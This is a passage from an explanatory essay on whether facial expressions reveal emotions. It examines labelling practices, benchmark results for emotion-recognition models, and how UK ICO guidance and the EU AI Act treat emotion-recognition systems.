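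Both methods assume that each emotion has its own facial expression. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the evidence, quote Microsoft's description of its emotion detection service, which said that emotions are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". (Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature.)

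Labellers who choose from a short list agree quite well. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that adults pick the expected emotion about 80% of the time for perhaps the most standard set of photographs. But the list produces some of that agreement. Someone shown a scowl and six emotion words can't answer "concentrating". When researchers told participants stories about determination or puzzlement instead of anger, the participants matched scowling faces to those stories. Barrett and colleagues add that choosing from a list can produce agreement even about invented emotions with made-up expressions. Of 87 studies in a 2002 analysis of how people read emotions, 83 relied only on choosing from a list.

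### How often people scowl when angry

To test whether emotions produce the expected faces, experimenters show participants something upsetting or funny, usually ask them how they feel, and record which facial muscles move. Trained coders describe the movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible movement a number, such as 4 for lowering the brows. The system does not assign emotions to the movements. Expert coders reach a reliability of about 0.80 on individual movements.

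Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Estimates of how often angry people scowl depend on how researchers count. Barrett put the figure at about 25% in a 2019 announcement by the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Waisman Center, while Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. On any of these figures, most angry people do something else with their faces, such as cry, smile or widen their eyes.

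These percentages show how often an angry person scowls. But software has to decide whether a scowling person is angry, and that also depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Most studies don't report that number. Suppose a camera records 2,000 people, of whom 100 are angry, and 25 of the angry people scowl.

| How often the other 1,900 people scowl | Their scowls | Share of all scowling people who are angry |
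|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 57% |
| 5% | 95 | 21% |
| 10% | 190 | 12% |

Software that detected scowls perfectly would miss 75 of the 100 angry people in each row, and in two of the rows most of the people it flagged wouldn't be angry. Testing it against labellers who equate scowls with anger would reveal none of these errors.

Facial expressions also depend on who is watching. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 fighters in one study and 25 of 119 in the other gave the kind of smile that supposedly marks genuine happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. In everyday conflicts with their parents, children raised their voices 42% of the time and scowled 16% of the time.

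The evidence from other cultures is thinner, and it mostly concerns how people read faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea take the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat to attack. Hadza people in Tanzania, describing faces in their own words, called smiling faces happy 44% of the time and scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry too. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during an emotion. The claim that such expressions are universal is therefore largely untested in the societies where testing it would be most informative.

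### Asking the person in the picture

In the knee study, replacing the radiologist's grade with the patient's own report of pain revealed information the grade had left out. A developer could likewise ask the people on camera what they felt. Self-reports are imperfect, since some people don't notice their feelings or can't put them into words, but they are closer to the emotion itself than a stranger's guess. No physical measurement is currently better. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same.

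Better labels wouldn't make faces more informative, however. If everyone in the middle row of the table reported their feelings perfectly, a model that sees only whether someone is scowling would learn to give scowling people a 21% chance of being angry and everyone else a 4% chance. Those probabilities would be accurate, but the model would never rate anyone as more likely to be angry than not. A real model could do better because faces contain more detail than one scowl, but only to the extent that the extra detail tracks what people feel. Changing the label would mainly help by showing how little the product can do.

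### The case for recognisable expressions

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of six emotions and found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between an emotion and its full predicted expression, or 0.23 if partial expressions counted. The correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of its expected expression averaged 0.30. They concluded that the emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) makes a reasonable case for recognisable expressions from much the same data. It argues that these associations are substantial, as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the combined effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

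The reply is right that the link is real and, by the standards of the field, strong, but it is still weak for judging one person. If anger and scowling both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.30 would let an observer use scowling to guess correctly whether someone was more or less angry than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Psychologists can learn a good deal from a correlation of that size when they compare groups, but it is little help to an employer watching one member of staff.

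The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* similarly argues that, in the wider dispute, the correlations between expressions and emotions are above zero and below one, so each side can refute an extreme version of the other's view and claim to have won. Ekman is the psychologist best known for arguing that a few basic emotions have universal expressions.

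Other defenders have changed the claim. In *Debate*, an exchange with two critics of the theory, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and argue that people also signal emotion through voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body. This is more plausible than the older theory, but it gives little support to software that analyses only faces.

Cowen and colleagues also found evidence outside the laboratory, by applying machine learning to recordings of real-world behaviour. Particular facial expressions occurred in similar situations around the world, which counts against the idea that they are arbitrary local customs. Bownds (2020) reproduces the study's abstract in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. But the situation doesn't establish what a person feels, since a guest at a wedding may smile while miserable.

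Barrett and colleagues think faces do carry meaning, but that it depends heavily on the situation, the person and the culture. A product that ignores all three is, in their view, at best incomplete. They also think current technology detects facial movements, not emotions.

### What current systems are tested on

Newer models haven't settled the dispute, because developers still test them largely against the same kind of label. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, a November 2026 survey, reports that established expression datasets are still a foundation for evaluating how well models read faces. Some newer tests also require a model to identify the facial movements that led to its answer. This is an improvement, since anyone can check whether the brows are lowered, but lowered brows don't show that the person was angry.

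A typical result comes from DFEW, a collection of film clips. Emotion-LLaMA, a model built to recognise emotions, matched the label on 59% of clips without further training and on 77% after training on the dataset, according to *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025). For disgust, the figures were 0% and 3%. A shortage of examples is a likelier explanation than disgust being unusually hard to see, since Durán and Fernández-Dols found that disgust had the strongest link with its expected face. The labels come from people who watched actors perform, so even a score of 100% would show only that the model agreed with those viewers.

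*MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), which covers emotions in images generally and not only in faces, casts doubt on the labels themselves. In its user studies, people sometimes preferred large models' answers to the dataset's "ground truth". The researchers therefore relabelled existing images, allowing several emotions per image instead of one. On the new labels, an older model such as GPT-4o could outperform a newer one such as GPT-5.1.

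Relabelling of this kind is worthwhile if the aim is to predict how viewers will interpret a picture, as an advertiser might want to. The construct being measured is then the viewers' impression, so viewers are the right people to ask. A company is at fault when it trains a model on these impressions and sells it as a detector of what the person on camera feels.

### What the ICO asks of labels

Annex A of the ICO's guidance uses emotion as its example of a risky label. It warns that labels are unlikely to capture the full complexity of human emotions or their context, and that this could have unfair effects in emotion recognition systems. It then advises organisations on labelling, and the table shows what each piece of advice would do for software whose labellers believe that a scowl means anger.

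| The ICO's advice | Likely effect on the emotion labels |
|---|---|
| Document clear criteria for labelling | Labellers agree more often, but a rule such as "lowered brows mean anger" makes them agree on the same mistake |
| Document lines of accountability | Somebody has to answer for the labels after a complaint |
| Train staff about implicit bias | Labellers may stop seeing anger more readily in one group's faces, but still take scowls for anger |
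| Include community groups and affected people in labelling | The fault comes to light if the people on camera say what they felt |
| Mark outputs as inferences and predictions, not facts | A manager reads "angry (inferred)" instead of "angry", from the same model |

Most of this advice would document the fault or reduce a different one. Involving affected people could reduce the fault itself, depending on what they do. A community group that labels photographs of strangers is guessing like any other labeller, although members from another culture might at least object to the list of emotions. Only the people in the photographs have direct knowledge of what they felt.

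The annex's best protection against this fault is its earlier advice on defining the problem. The ICO says organisations should work out whether they can observe the thing they want to predict or only indirect signs of it, examine whether the target is valid, and test their assumptions at every stage. It also warns that some properties may be impossible to represent by any proxy. A developer who took this advice seriously would compare the software's output with what people reported feeling, and would probably find the problem before selling anything. But the annex doesn't specify such a test, or how weak the link between proxy and construct must be before the project should stop.

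### Where the British guidance stands

The annex sets out what organisations "should" do. It was last updated on 15 March 2023, before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes are now in force, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. The Act changed the rules on automated decisions. The ICO described this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, in draft guidance published for consultation on 31 March 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The annex's guidance on solely automated decisions is therefore out of date. Its advice on labels relies on the principles of fairness and accuracy, so the change affects it much less.

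Shadow AI Watch, a site that tracks AI rules, reports that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The ICO (2026) listed the code among its priorities for 2026/27. *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 21 August that the regulator was still preparing it. The duty to prepare a code doesn't determine its guidance on labels, or whether it will keep the annex's advice to question the target itself.

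### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union has gone further in workplaces and educational institutions. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned selling or using AI to infer people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble partly justifies the ban by citing such systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues use the same three criteria to judge the evidence on faces.

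The exceptions don't follow from that reasoning. If a face is a poor guide to fear, it remains a poor guide when the purpose is to keep a machine operator safe, and a missed warning may do more harm there than in an office. A medical or safety purpose can justify accepting some errors, but only if someone has shown that the system detects the emotion often enough to help. (The preamble doesn't count tiredness and pain as emotions, so the ban leaves alone a camera that checks whether a driver is falling asleep.)

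Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. A shop may not use it on its cashiers, for example, but the ban doesn't stop the shop from using it on customers. For high-risk systems that learn from data, Article 10 tells the provider to manage its datasets in a way that suits the system's purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act. The practices that Article 10 lists include:

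- how the provider prepares the data, including labelling and cleaning;
- its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
- whether the datasets are suitable, and what gaps they have;
- possible biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

The duty to state assumptions comes closest to addressing the fault. A provider of emotion software would have to write down what its labels represent. If it wrote "what the person felt", an assessor could ask for evidence, and labels chosen by strangers would not provide it. If it wrote "what viewers thought the person felt", the statement would be true, but an assessor could object that the product is sold as an emotion detector. However, the provider could also state its assumption in a technical file, cite the 80% agreement as support, and carry on unless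 someone with the power to object read the file and knew the research.

The duty to look for bias helps less. A provider would normally compare error rates between groups, using the labels as the truth. If labellers mistake concentration for anger equally often in everyone, the comparison shows no difference. If they make this mistake more often with one group, the model learns to do the same, and its error rates against the labels may still be equal across groups. To detect either problem, the provider needs evidence besides the labels, such as self-reports.

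The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made it easier to run such comparisons. A new Article 4a lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards, among other conditions. For systems that aren't high-risk, the article creates no obligation to look for bias.

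The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment did not change the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, or Article 10's list of data practices.

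A grace period for systems already on the market extends the effect of the delay. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company with an emotion detector trained on strangers' guesses therefore has until December 2027 to put it on sale, and may not have to explain its labels afterwards.

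### Declining to build

Of all these rules, only the ban would reliably have kept the faulty label from affecting staff and students. It works even if nobody detects the fault, because an inspector only has to establish what the system is for and where the company uses it, which is far easier than finding out what thousands of people were feeling. The ICO allows for the same decision but doesn't require it. Using live facial recognition as an example, it says that equal accuracy across groups doesn't make a system lawful or fair, and that data protection involves asking whether an organisation should process the data "in the first place".

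Declining to build a system is the right remedy if the features lack the information, because neither new labels nor a better model can supply it. But a ban also rules out systems that might work. Barrett and colleagues suggest recording the same person in many situations and combining the face with voice, posture, bodily changes and surroundings. They think only such a wide range of measurements is likely to identify emotions reliably. This would require far more surveillance than a camera pointed at a face, so an employer could have good reasons to refuse such a system even if it were accurate.

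A developer can also build narrower software that reports only what a face is doing, such as "brows lowered", which trained coders can check. Under the Act's preamble, detecting an obvious smile or frown doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. In a 2017 contest between 38 algorithms for this kind of coding, accuracy fell below 83% on everyday images, compared with over 90% in ideal laboratory conditions. But someone can find those mistakes by looking at the picture again.
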